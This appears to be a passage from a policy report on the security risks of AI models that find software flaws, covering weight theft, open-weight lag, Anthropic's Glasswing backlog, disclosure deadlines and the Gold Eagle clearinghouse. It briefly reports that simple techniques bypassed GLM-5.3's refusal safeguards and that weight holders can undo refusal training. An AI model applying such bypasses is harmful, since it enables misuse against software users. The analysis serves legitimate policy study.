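Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot, gives a rough idea of the equipment a thief would need. Its weights take up 1.4 terabytes, according to Forkast. An ordinary portable hard drive, like the one Williams used, can hold that much. Running the model is harder, because the weights have to fit in the memory of AI chips for it to run at a useful speed. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so one copy of the model would need at least ten of them. A state or a rich criminal group could get that many chips, though most individuals could not.

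A thief who wants to search a lot of software needs many copies running at once, or a few running for a long time. IAPS cites tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in which giving models ten times as much computing power improved their performance on simulated attacks by up to 59 per cent.

Individual attacks are cheap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* prices one long attempt to attack a simulated company network at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. IAPS put Mythos Preview's running costs at roughly five times those of Opus 4.6, so the same attempt would cost about $425. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, researchers used GLM-5.3 to build working exploits from Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users, at roughly $1,000 per exploit.

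These costs assume ordinary use, and a thief who had to get chips secretly would pay more upfront. Computing power limits how many people could use a stolen model and how much software they could search, but it gives very little protection to a particular ministry targeted by a foreign intelligence service.

### How soon free models catch up

A stolen model also becomes less valuable when anyone can download an equally good one. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) ranks GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, first among open-weight models on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report its score as 160 in *The Epoch Brief*. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March and GPT-5.5 had scored 162 in April, so the best open-weight model was about where the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier.

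Suppose a thief copies a leading closed model on the day of its release. If the lag stays the same, an equally good free model will appear six to seven months later. The thief's head start is the lag minus the model's age at the time of the theft:

| When the thief copies the model | Head start over free models |
|---|---|
| Two months before release | 8–9 months |
| On release day | 6–7 months |
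| Three months after release | 3–4 months |
| Seven months after release | None |

Unreleased models are therefore the most valuable ones to steal, and a developer that tightens security only at launch leaves them poorly protected.

A model that is far ahead of its rivals gives the thief longer. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, scored 165. When Epoch AI published its estimate on 16 October, 192 days later, GLM-5.3 was still five points short. Uren (2026) had argued in June that progress in open-weight models made the debate over restricting Mythos moot. On Epoch AI's index that was at least three and a half months too early. Anthropic's own researchers thought the gap had practically closed by 29 September, when Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, wrote that freely available models with similar skills "have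 now arrived". (Anthropic competes with Z.ai.)

The lag is uncertain, and Mantell and Stewart caution that some scores come from only a few tests. In July AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In its tests, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model four months older on short tasks and one nearly seven months older on long simulated attacks. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, also found GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier.

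These figures don't show that the gap widened again between July and October, because AISI compared release dates, whereas Epoch AI also counted the weeks since GLM-5.3's release. The lag seems to be shorter in general ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed models on 3 December.

A stolen model still works after free models overtake it, whereas a patched exploit is useless on an updated machine. The thief loses the lead, because vendors and other hackers can now search the same software equally well. In the invented example, suppose the thief now finds only 6 new flaws a month and others patch 40 per cent of the thief's flaws each month. The thief's supply will fall towards 15 flaws (6 divided by 0.4) rather than zero. It will fall more slowly if vendors don't search, and hardly at all for software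 that nobody maintains.

Once a free model matches a stolen one, the capability that one thief had becomes available to everyone with the chips to run it. This does not make bystanders safer, but the theft matters less from then on, because attackers could do the same damage with the free model. Most of the blowback from stolen weights would therefore come in the first months, before free models catch up.

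### What has leaked so far

Before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, journalists at *Fortune* obtained an unpublished company blog post about it. The draft called the model "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. The leak embarrassed Anthropic, whose business depends on keeping secrets, but it gave rivals only a description of the model and no software they could run.

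The second incident was potentially more serious. Bloomberg reported in April that a small group had been using Mythos Preview without permission. According to Fortune's summary of the report (2026), one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's online location using details of Anthropic's past practices that other hackers had taken from Mercor, a company that helps train AI models. The group had used the model continuously since its release, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when Bloomberg published.

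The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* dates the first access to launch day. Anthropic has publicly confirmed much less. A spokesperson quoted in eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* said the company was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's systems. The company also said it had found no evidence that its core systems were affected. The details about the contractor, the guessed address and the group's harmless intentions come from Bloomberg's reporting.

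If that reporting is right, the group could run the model but never had a copy of it. Anthropic could cut off its access, and every request passed through computers where someone could in principle have noticed it. The group still seems to have used one of the most closely guarded models in the world for about two weeks. A spy service with the same access could have collected a large number of exploits in that time and kept them after its access was cut off.

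As far as the published accounts show, no one copied weights in either incident, but developers have lost control of weights before. In 2023 someone posted the weights of LLaMA, a model that Meta had shared with approved researchers, on a public message board. In January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked an older model. In both cases the developer had given the file to outsiders and could not get it back after it leaked.

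Neither LLaMA nor the Mistral model was the most capable of its day. By the end of 2024, none of the leading American developers had publicly confirmed the theft of its best model's weights. This is only weak evidence that none had been stolen, because a developer may go years without noticing a theft, as Trenchant did.

### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can also imitate a model without access to its weights. In *distillation*, a developer trains its own model on a strong model's answers to a very large number of questions. The result is a cheaper model that behaves somewhat like the original.

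Anthropic has publicly accused three Chinese companies of doing this to Claude. The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10,000 vulnerabilities* reports Anthropic's figures of more than 150,000 exchanges for DeepSeek, more than 3.4 million for Moonshot and more than 13 million for MiniMax, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In April 2026 a White House memorandum accused China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to extract the abilities of American models. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, later alleged that Moonshot had covertly copied Anthropic's Fable model, according to Forkast.

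These are allegations by a competitor and by a government in a trade dispute with China. Anthropic can count the accounts and messages on its own servers, so those figures are probably about right. Outsiders would find it much harder to check who was behind the accounts and how much their models learned from the answers.

Distillation may not spread hacking ability. The subjects Anthropic listed for Moonshot and DeepSeek were reasoning, coding, computer vision, logic and alignment techniques, not hacking. When the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, CAISI scored it at 32 per cent. The Decoder reported that the leading American models averaged about 76 per cent and suggested that distillation might explain the gap. Filters that block hacking requests leave a copier few good examples of hacking to learn from, so they may protect the skill from imitation as well as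 misuse.

That protection may not last long, because a developer that has copied general coding ability can add hacking skills through its own training. Moonshot's next model did far better on the company's own exploit test, and Moonshot attributed the model's skill to security material and tasks in its own training.

Distillation cannot be undone either. Anthropic can close the accounts, but the answers stay with whoever collected them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun to share information about suspected campaigns, which may help them close such accounts sooner.

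### RAND's security levels

Much of the current thinking about protecting weights goes back to *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Sella Nevo and colleagues published at RAND in 2024. They identified 38 ways to attack the systems that hold a model's weights and proposed five levels of security. Each level should stop a stronger class of attacker than the one below:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Most they would spend on one operation |
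|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | $1,000 |
| 2 | Skilled individuals looking for an easy target | $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | $1 million |
| 4 | Leading spy services on routine operations | $10 million |
| 5 | The best spy services on their highest priorities | $1 billion |

Nevo and colleagues recommended keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely controlled systems, reducing the number of people who can access them, and preparing for disloyal employees. They thought no company could yet reach level 5, and that doing so would take years of research and help from governments.

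Organisations have a poor record of protecting hacking tools, even from attackers at level 3. Insiders took tools from both the CIA and Trenchant, which had far more experience of guarding secrets than most AI companies.

Companies have since used these levels, or similar ones, in their own policies. Google DeepMind's safety framework of February 2025 refers to them directly and recommends roughly level 2 for models that could give substantial help with cyberattacks. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted a stricter standard for Claude Opus 4, aimed at organised criminals and most other attackers without state backing. It explicitly excluded states that single out the company and insiders with unusually deep access, who have the best chance of stealing a valuable model. Both documents set targets, which are not evidence that a skilled intruder would fail.

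One of Anthropic's security measures limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights. Because the weights are so large, this makes them slow to copy out. At a gigabit per second, copying a file the size of Kimi K3's weights would take a little over three hours. At a hundredth of that speed it would take 13 days, which gives security staff far more time to notice. The limit would do little to protect a single exploit, which is much smaller, and it does nothing to stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a hard drive.

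### Making a model less useful if it spreads

A developer can also try to make the weights less useful to whoever obtains them. Developers of open-weight models have the most reason to do this, because they give the weights to everyone. The usual method is to screen users' requests and train the model to refuse harmful ones.

Z.ai did both with GLM-5.3, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), and delayed releasing the weights on safety grounds. A researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly giving that reason for a delay.

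Fasano and colleagues got past these safeguards with simple techniques in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated tests, whereas the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. Screening works only while the developer controls the servers. AISI adds that someone with the weights can often easily undo the training that makes a model refuse requests. A thief who took Claude's weights would have the same advantage, so Claude's better result applies only while Anthropic runs the model.

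Moonshot tried to remove the hacking skill itself from its model. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws during training. It traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in a later stage of trial-and-error learning. Moonshot removed both from the training of the version it planned to release and kept the ordinary coding tasks. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) quotes the company's aim of not extending "the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with open weights.

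Moonshot then gave two versions of the model recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual defences on. Each had three attempts per flaw to run its own code. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the scores alongside those of two other open-weight models:

| Model | Flaws exploited |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
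| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

The released model failed on 19 per cent of the flaws, twice the uncut model's 9.5 per cent. But it kept about five-sixths of the improvement that the new training had added since Kimi K3 (47.7 of 57.2 percentage points). A hacker would hardly notice the difference, and the ability to exploit flaws seems to come largely from being good at programming, which Moonshot did not want to remove.

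By its own figures, Moonshot kept roughly to its stated aim. Without the cuts, K3.1 Pro would have overtaken DeepSeek's model on this test. The released version gives attackers little that they couldn't already download. But this policy depends on what other developers release. If DeepSeek releases a model that is better at hacking next month, Moonshot can release one too without breaking its rule.

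Removing the material also has a drawback for defenders. Moonshot argues that open-weight models help organisations check old software that nobody else examines, and a model that is worse at exploiting flaws will probably be somewhat worse at that. Restoring the missing training is harder than removing a refusal, because it takes suitable examples as well as computing power. But someone with the weights and a leaked collection of exploits would have most of what they need to restore it.

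## Holding thousands of vulnerabilities found by AI

A company that uses AI to find software flaws for defenders also ends up with a stockpile of them, because its models find flaws much faster than people can check, report and patch them. Until users install a patch, each flaw is as useful to an attacker as one a spy agency kept on purpose. The best-documented case is Anthropic's Project Glasswing.

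### How the backlog builds up

Suppose Claude Mythos Preview finds the caption flaw in the photo viewer, which volunteers maintain as open-source software. The flaw is at first a "candidate", which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that nobody has yet checked. One of six outside security firms then has to reproduce the crash, judge how serious it is and write a report. The volunteers have to write, test and release a patch, and users have to install it. The flaw may wait behind hundreds of others at each step.

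Checking the AI's findings is the first bottleneck. When Anthropic used Claude to search the Firefox browser for flaws, Claude found fifty more inputs that crashed it in the time Anthropic's researchers took to check and submit the first flaw. Mozilla, Firefox's developer, asked them to send everything in bulk without checking each one. Some open-source projects have made the same request, but most candidates still wait for a person to check them.

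Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave the first detailed figures on 22 May 2026. About 50 partner organisations had found more than 10,000 serious flaws (those of high or critical severity). Anthropic had also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. This produced 23,019 candidate flaws, of which the model rated 6,202 serious. Reviewers had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202 and found that 90.6 per cent were real flaws but only 62.4 per cent were serious.

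Anthropic had by then reported about 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Another 827 were confirmed but still unreported, and some maintainers had asked the company to slow down. Anthropic said a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. That average can only cover flaws that already had a patch, so it is little help in estimating how long the other 455 or so would take.

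A public dashboard from Anthropic (2026) has newer figures, from 2 November. For comparison, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, recorded the dashboard's totals for 22 May. Anthropic also publishes a ledger of individual findings, which Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked in September for the security company VulnCheck. These counts cover open-source flaws of every severity:

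| Date in 2026 | Candidates | Reported to maintainers | Patched, per dashboard | Patched share of reports | Fixed, per ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 | 6% | 27 |
| 8 September | 26,153 | – | – | – | 202 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 5,087 | 629 | 12% | 217 |

The patched share doubled between May and November, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Reviewers had confirmed 6,009 flaws, of which Anthropic had reported 1,862, leaving roughly 4,100 confirmed but unreported. Nobody had checked or reported some 28,000 other candidates.

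It is hard to estimate how many of those 28,000 candidates are real. Reviewers confirmed 94.2 per cent of the candidates they examined, but they gave priority to those that looked serious. The confirmation rate for unchecked candidates can be much lower. The maintainers of curl rejected 19 of 34 such reports, confirmed six as minor and had yet to assess nine, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Curl's code is unusually clean, so other projects would probably confirm a larger share. Even if only half of the 28,000 candidates are real, there are 14,000 flaws.

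### What the critics count

VulnCheck calls the results "a staggering failure", citing the ledger's 217 fixes. The dashboard, from the same company as the ledger, gave 629 on the same day, and it isn't clear why the figures differ. VulnCheck's own list partly supports the higher figure. It contains 442 officially numbered flaws credited to Anthropic, though a flaw can have a number without having a patch. Attackers are known to have exploited two of the 442. The flaws may be of little use to attackers, or patches may have come in time. We can't infer much from this about the flaws still in the queue, most of which have no number yet.

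Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, accepts part of VulnCheck's critique but points out that outsiders can measure only the open-source work. If Microsoft or Cisco uses Mythos to find a flaw in its own product and quietly fixes it, the flaw never appears in Anthropic's ledger. Companies can also fix their own code without waiting for volunteers. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model.

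The partners' total is far larger than the open-source one. In October Anthropic said Glasswing had uncovered at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July (The Hacker News, *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams*, 2026). More than 33,000 of them, including some from Anthropic's own open-source scans, were serious. The company based its figures on a survey of some of the partners and expected the true impact to be at least five times higher. It did not say how many of the flaws had been patched. If the partners had fixed nine-tenths of the 129,000, about 12,900 would remain, nearly three times the number of unpatched open-source reports. These would be spread over many organisations, since Anthropic added about 150 to the original 50 in June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

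### How many flaws a programme holds at once

If the size of a stockpile is steady, it equals the number of flaws found per day multiplied by the average number of days the programme holds each one. (This is Little's law, from the mathematics of queues, and it works equally well for customers in a shop.)

| Flaws found per day | Average days each is held | Flaws held at any time |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 90 | 3,600 |
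| 20 | 90 | 1,800 |
| 40 | 45 | 1,800 |
| 20 | 45 | 900 |

Halving either the number of flaws found per day or the time taken to patch them halves the stockpile, so a thief who copies it gets 1,800 flaws rather than 3,600. Patching faster is safer for everyone else, because a programme that finds 20 flaws a day instead of 40 leaves the other 20 in the software, where an attacker with a similar model can find them.

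The longer the programme holds flaws, the more of them others will also find in that time. At 40 a day, the programme finds 14,600 flaws a year. If others rediscover 12.7 per cent of flaws a year, the revised Harvard figure, they will find about 480 of these if the programme holds each flaw for 90 days, and about 240 if it holds each for 45 days.

The law applies only when as many flaws leave the stockpile as enter it, and Glasswing's open-source work is far from meeting that condition. In the 164 days between the May and November counts, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and patched about three. At that pace, they would need nearly four years to clear the 4,458 unpatched reports, even if Anthropic sent no more. That estimate is probably somewhat too high, because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it and some unchecked reports are false alarms.

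Finding more vulnerabilities therefore won't help much unless repair speeds up too. When Glasswing began, Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security organisations, in addition to usage credits for its partners. The credits also pay for some repair work, since the model can suggest patches. But The Hacker News cites research by 1Password and Veracode showing that patches written by AI can introduce new flaws, so a maintainer still has to check them.

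### The companies' disclosure terms

Software companies and researchers have long followed a convention that gives a vendor about 90 days to fix a flaw before the finder makes it public. In November 2026 Anthropic decided that this was too long. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the period for flaws it reports from 1 January 2027. The full terms are in Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) takes a different approach, with no fixed deadlines:

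| Situation | Anthropic, reports before 2027 | Anthropic, reports from 2027 | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious flaw | Public after 90 days | Public after 30 days | Usually public only with the vendor's consent |
| Other flaw | Public after 90 days | Public after 45 days | The same |
| Attackers already exploiting it | 7 days | 7 days | May publish without consent |
| Patch released | Full details 45 days later | Full details 30 days later | No fixed time |
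| Maintainer doesn't reply | Outside coordinator after 30 days | Outside coordinator after 15 days | May publish or tell public bodies |

A maintainer who is making progress can get 14 more days from Anthropic, or seven if attackers are already exploiting the flaw. Anthropic will also negotiate longer periods for software that is hard to update, such as the systems that run power stations. It promises to agree on a pace with a project before sending it many reports. This eases the load on maintainers, but any flaw Anthropic holds back for that reason stays in the stockpile longer.

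Anthropic counts its deadlines from the day it reports a flaw, so the roughly 4,100 confirmed flaws it has not reported and the 28,000 unchecked candidates have no deadline. A flaw could wait six months for a reviewer before its 30-day count begins.

Anthropic has also missed its own deadlines. In June VulnCheck noticed that ten flaws were still secret after the 90-day limit, and that another 168 would reach the limit within a month. In November Anthropic acknowledged that some serious flaws were overdue and gave the maintainers of the affected software another 30 days. OpenAI hasn't set any deadlines, so outsiders can't tell when it is holding a flaw for too long.

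Anthropic gave rising rediscovery as its main reason for the change, since a flaw that one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another. There is some support for this in its ledger, where VulnCheck counted two duplicates in September and 1,670 in November, or 23 per cent of the 7,349 entries. Most of that increase probably reflects when Anthropic updated its records rather than a rise in rediscovery over those two months, and some of the flaws may have been known before Claude found them. Still, 23 per cent is high enough that relying on a flaw to stay secret for 90 days seems unwise.

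Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for zero-days and did much to establish the 90-day convention, is also shortening its disclosure deadline. The deadline will be 60 days from February 2027 and 30 days from January 2028, according to Arghire (2026) in *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*.

A deadline makes a flaw public whether or not anyone has fixed it. If maintainers keep patching three flaws a day while Anthropic reports 21, a 30-day limit will expose many unpatched flaws. Attackers can now turn published details into working exploits within a day, though users would at least know which programs to disconnect or restrict. The new limit will help most with companies that can reassign programmers when they have to. It may do more harm than good for a volunteer who already works on security every evening, unless the report comes with a nearly finished patch.

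### Gold Eagle

Some of these flaws now reach governments. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse in consultation with the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the national cyber director (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The clearinghouse would coordinate who scans which software, find and check flaws itself, and decide which patches are most urgent. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure would take part voluntarily.

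The White House announced the result, Gold Eagle, on 14 July, according to Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reported that it was already operating and that open-source providers were taking part.

A clearinghouse could shorten the queue. If Anthropic, OpenAI and a bank all scan the same photo viewer, its volunteers may receive three reports of the caption flaw and have to work out that they describe one mistake. A clearinghouse that receives all three can merge them. It can also see what the volunteers may not know, that the viewer's code is inside thousands of hospital scanners, and move the flaw up the list.

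Critics have focused on what the order leaves open. It covers distributing patches but sets no procedure or deadline for doing so. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, was slightly unfair in complaining that the order provides for measuring how well AI models hack but not for getting the flaws they find to defenders. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026), it was also unclear at the clearinghouse's launch how companies would join and how the government would protect sensitive details. GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* concluded that success depends on whether companies trust the system enough to share what they find.

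The order also directs officials to look for grant money for people developing "advanced AI vulnerability detection". Glasswing's figures suggest that detection needs money less than any other part of the work.

### The European reporting duty

The European Union collects far fewer flaws, but they are more urgent. Since 11 September 2026, its Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report any flaw in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go to a national computer security team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

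A flaw that Claude finds in the photo viewer doesn't fall under this duty until someone uses it in an attack. Google counted 141 exploited flaws worldwide in the first eight months of 2026, so the EU's collection of unpatched ones is probably in the dozens rather than the thousands. But anyone who stole the collection would know that every flaw in it works, because attackers have already used them all.

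### Are the collections targets?

Attackers have targeted lists of unfixed flaws before. In 2015 Mozilla disclosed that an intruder had used a stolen password to read private entries in its bug tracker. The entries described 53 severe flaws, ten of them still unfixed when the intruder saw them, and Mozilla believed the intruder had used one to attack Firefox users. Former Microsoft employees told Reuters in 2017 that hackers had broken into the company's database of unfixed flaws in 2013.

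Turning a stolen bug report into an exploit used to take a skilled person. It now takes much less skill, because a good report contains a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, which is roughly what the ExploitGym benchmark gives an AI agent. GPT-6 Astra solved 42 per cent of the benchmark's tasks. A thief with a comparable model and 3,600 reports might therefore get well over a thousand exploits, though fewer would work against software with all its defences on.

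On the other hand, a thief with such a model could search for flaws without stealing anything. Stolen reports would still save the thief the work of searching, and would show which flaws defenders already knew about and would soon patch. A collection is most valuable to thieves while its owner has a better model than they do. For Mythos Preview, that advantage lasted about six months, judging by Epoch AI's index.

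Many parties hold details of the flaws found through Glasswing, including Anthropic, six review firms, about 200 partners and hundreds of maintainers. One break-in is therefore unlikely to expose everything, but attackers have many possible targets. Outsiders reportedly reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access within weeks of its launch. A central clearinghouse gives attackers fewer targets, but each break-in could expose far more. Gold Eagle's hosts have also been breached. Intruders got into two CISA systems in early 2024, and that December the Treasury disclosed that Chinese state hackers had reached some of its employees' computers.

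A programme can prove what it holds without revealing it. For each finding in its ledger, Anthropic publishes a *hash*, a short string computed from the full description. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but once the company publishes the description, anyone can check that the two match. Outsiders can therefore see how long Anthropic has held each listed flaw. The American government tells them less about its own stockpile. The ledger leaves out roughly 30,600 candidates, so outsiders can't check those in this way.

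### May spy agencies use what they learn?

The NSA breaks into foreign computers and also advises Gold Eagle. Executive Order 14409 neither permits nor forbids it to use flaws that it learns about there. If a company reported the caption flaw to the clearinghouse and the volunteers needed two months to patch it, NSA operators who saw the report could use the flaw against a foreign ministry during that time. They could do this without delaying the patch, so they could claim that nobody at home was worse off.

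That argument works only if the agency has no influence over the timing. The clearinghouse ranks patches by urgency, and an agency that is using a flaw in an operation has a reason to want its patch ranked lower. Using the flaw also shows it to the target, who may copy the exploit before American hospitals have the patch, much as Buckeye seems to have done with the NSA's tools. There is no public evidence that the NSA has used Gold Eagle this way, but a foreign software company deciding whether to join can't rule it out.

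The NSA will also see some of the models early. The order lets developers voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them, and the NSA's director decides which models qualify. In May the Pentagon confirmed that it was using Mythos to find and patch flaws in government systems, according to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*. If officials find a flaw in commercial software this way, it is newly discovered, so under the 2017 charter it should go to the equities board. It is less clear how the charter applies to a flaw that a company hands to Gold Eagle, because the government didn't discover it and the company expects it to get fixed.

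In October 2023, about fifty European experts signed an open letter warning that the draft Cyber Resilience Act would give dozens of government bodies a real-time database of unpatched flaws, which would attract hackers and tempt intelligence services. They wanted the law to explicitly ban using the reports for spying or attacks, and to require reporting only after a fix was available. EU lawmakers kept the requirement to give a warning within 24 hours, but allowed the national team that receives a report to delay passing it on for security reasons.

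### Who should decide?

Melissa Hathaway, who led a review of cybersecurity policy for President Obama in 2009, called in 2026 for countries to coordinate software repairs. The backlog is a good reason to do so. Hospitals in the United States, Kenya and Germany often use the same photo viewer, and the volunteers who maintain it may live in a fourth country. If each government runs its own clearinghouse, those volunteers could receive several sets of reports with different priorities. Countries that pooled money and programmers could increase the number of patches per day, which deadlines alone don't do.

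This kind of coordination is hard to arrange between governments that hack each other. China already requires vendors to report flaws to a ministry that shares them with its main spy service, and the United States has put the NSA alongside its clearinghouse. Each would suspect the other of joining to read the list of flaws. American states and private groups have already started their own smaller sharing schemes, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026). Having several schemes spreads the risk of a leak but brings back duplicate reports.

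Leaving the decisions to AI companies has problems too. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) found "something fishy" in the company's figures and objected that it asked for trust without releasing the details. At first, Glasswing's partners had to keep their findings within the programme. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic dropped that rule in May, when some members of Congress were worried that such limits would hold back other defenders. The episode suggests that outside pressure works, but also that a private company had been deciding which organisations could hear about flaws in software they all used. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body, with members from companies and governments, might eventually be best suited to run the work.

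Much of the disagreement is about who should hold the technical details, but a coordinator can merge duplicates and set priorities without most of them. It mainly needs to know which program has the flaw, roughly where it is and how much damage it could do. The finder can send the input that triggers the flaw straight to the maintainer. A spy who read the coordinator's list would still learn where to look, which would be of some use to anyone with a capable model, but would not get thousands of tested inputs from which to build exploits. Neither Hathaway's international effort nor Gold Eagle would need to store those inputs centrally.

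## Retention, disclosure and incident rules for offensive AI

The American equities board normally meets once a month and considers flaws one at a time. In September 2026, Daniel and Jason Healey argued that this must change because AI is about to give agencies far more flaws that they could keep for offensive operations.

### A process built for dozens of flaws

In 2016 Healey asked an audience of hackers whether they thought the NSA held thousands, hundreds or dozens of vulnerabilities. According to Fortune (2016), nobody raised a hand for dozens. Healey had expected to find hundreds, but he estimated dozens based on interviews, public documents and budget information.

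A monthly meeting can handle dozens of flaws. If a government programme found them as fast as Anthropic reported flaws to open-source maintainers between May and November 2026, about 21 a day, each meeting would face about 640. At five minutes per flaw, the members would need about 53 hours.

But the members would not need to discuss most of the 640 flaws. Daniel and Healey recall that some flaws were so dangerous that the NSA's own hackers wanted to tell the vendor, and many others would be of no use to a spy. A large number of flaws is mainly a problem if the board has to consider every one. It could manage with far fewer hours if it heard only requests to keep a flaw and the rest went to vendors automatically.

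An article in The Cipher Brief argues that publishing more flaws won't protect ordinary Americans, because they are already at risk from published flaws that have gone unfixed for up to ten years. It recommends making devices install patches by default instead. IAPS cites a survey that supports part of this argument, in which only 15 per cent of 150 organisations with industrial control equipment installed patches at least monthly. Still, publishing a flaw lets a careful hospital protect itself, which it can't do while the flaw is secret. Automatic patching also depends on disclosure, because a vendor can't write a patch until someone tells it about the flaw.

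### Disclosure by default

Willcockson, in *Revamping the Vulnerabilities Equities Process*, wants a statute that makes coordinated disclosure the default. Schwartz and Knake asked for the same default in 2016, but through an executive order. Agencies neglected the process for several years after 2010, and a statute would be harder to neglect.

The charter already favours disclosure in principle, but a flaw stays secret while its case waits for a meeting. If disclosure were the actual default, the agency would have, say, ten business days to ask to keep a flaw secret, and would otherwise have to send it to the vendor. An agency that found 640 flaws in a month might ask to keep ten of them, and the board could debate those properly.

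The cases also suggest limiting how many flaws an agency may keep. A leak can expose a whole stockpile at once, so a cap of 50 would mean that no leak could expose more than 50 flaws. Once at the cap, the agency would have to give up its least useful flaw to add a new one. This would be less of a burden than it would have been ten years ago, because AI makes replacements easier to find.

Disclosing hundreds of flaws a month would add to a queue that maintainers already can't clear. War on the Rocks declared the existing disclosure process dead because vendors had patched fewer than 1 per cent of the flaws Mythos found. By November they had still patched only 12 per cent of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported. Melissa Hathaway's article on disclosure, whose abstract appears in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier, 2026), calls for sustained investment in automated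 repair. IAPS proposes government rewards modelled on a German programme that pays maintainers for fixing flaws as well as researchers for finding them.

Maintainers could find a government's vulnerability reports easier to handle than most. Valsorda (2026), in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, argues that maintainers can now find possible flaws with their own AI models, and that the hard part is telling which are real. Valsorda, who used to lead security for the Go programming language, thinks a stranger's report is about as reliable as a model's output. An agency that has already written an exploit knows the flaw is real. If it also sends a test case and a proposed patch, it removes most of the work that makes reports a burden.

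### How long an agency may keep a flaw

For the flaws that the board does let an agency keep, it needs a time limit. The rediscovery rate can provide one.

Let r again be the yearly chance that somebody else finds the flaw, so that the chance of a find within T years is 1 − (1 − r)^T. Now let p be the largest chance of rediscovery that the board will accept. Setting the two equal gives (1 − r)^T = 1 − p, and taking logarithms of both sides gives:

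T = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − r)

The table gives T in months:

| Yearly rediscovery rate, r | If the board accepts p = 5% | p = 10% | p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND's yearly median) | 10.5 | 21.5 | 45.6 |
| 12.7% (Harvard's revised figure) | 4.5 | 9.3 | 19.7 |
| 20% | 2.8 | 5.7 | 12.0 |
| 50% | 0.9 | 1.8 | 3.9 |

A board that accepts a 10 per cent chance of rediscovery can wait about 1.8 years at the RAND rate, but only about eight weeks if r is 50 per cent. Nobody has measured a rate that high; it is a hypothetical case in which AI has made rediscovery much more common.

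The American and British processes both review retained flaws once a year, so the chance that somebody else finds a flaw between reviews equals the annual rediscovery rate. That rate was perhaps 6 to 13 per cent when people searched with older tools. If it has since risen to 50 per cent, keeping the yearly schedule means accepting an even chance that somebody else finds the flaw before its next review.

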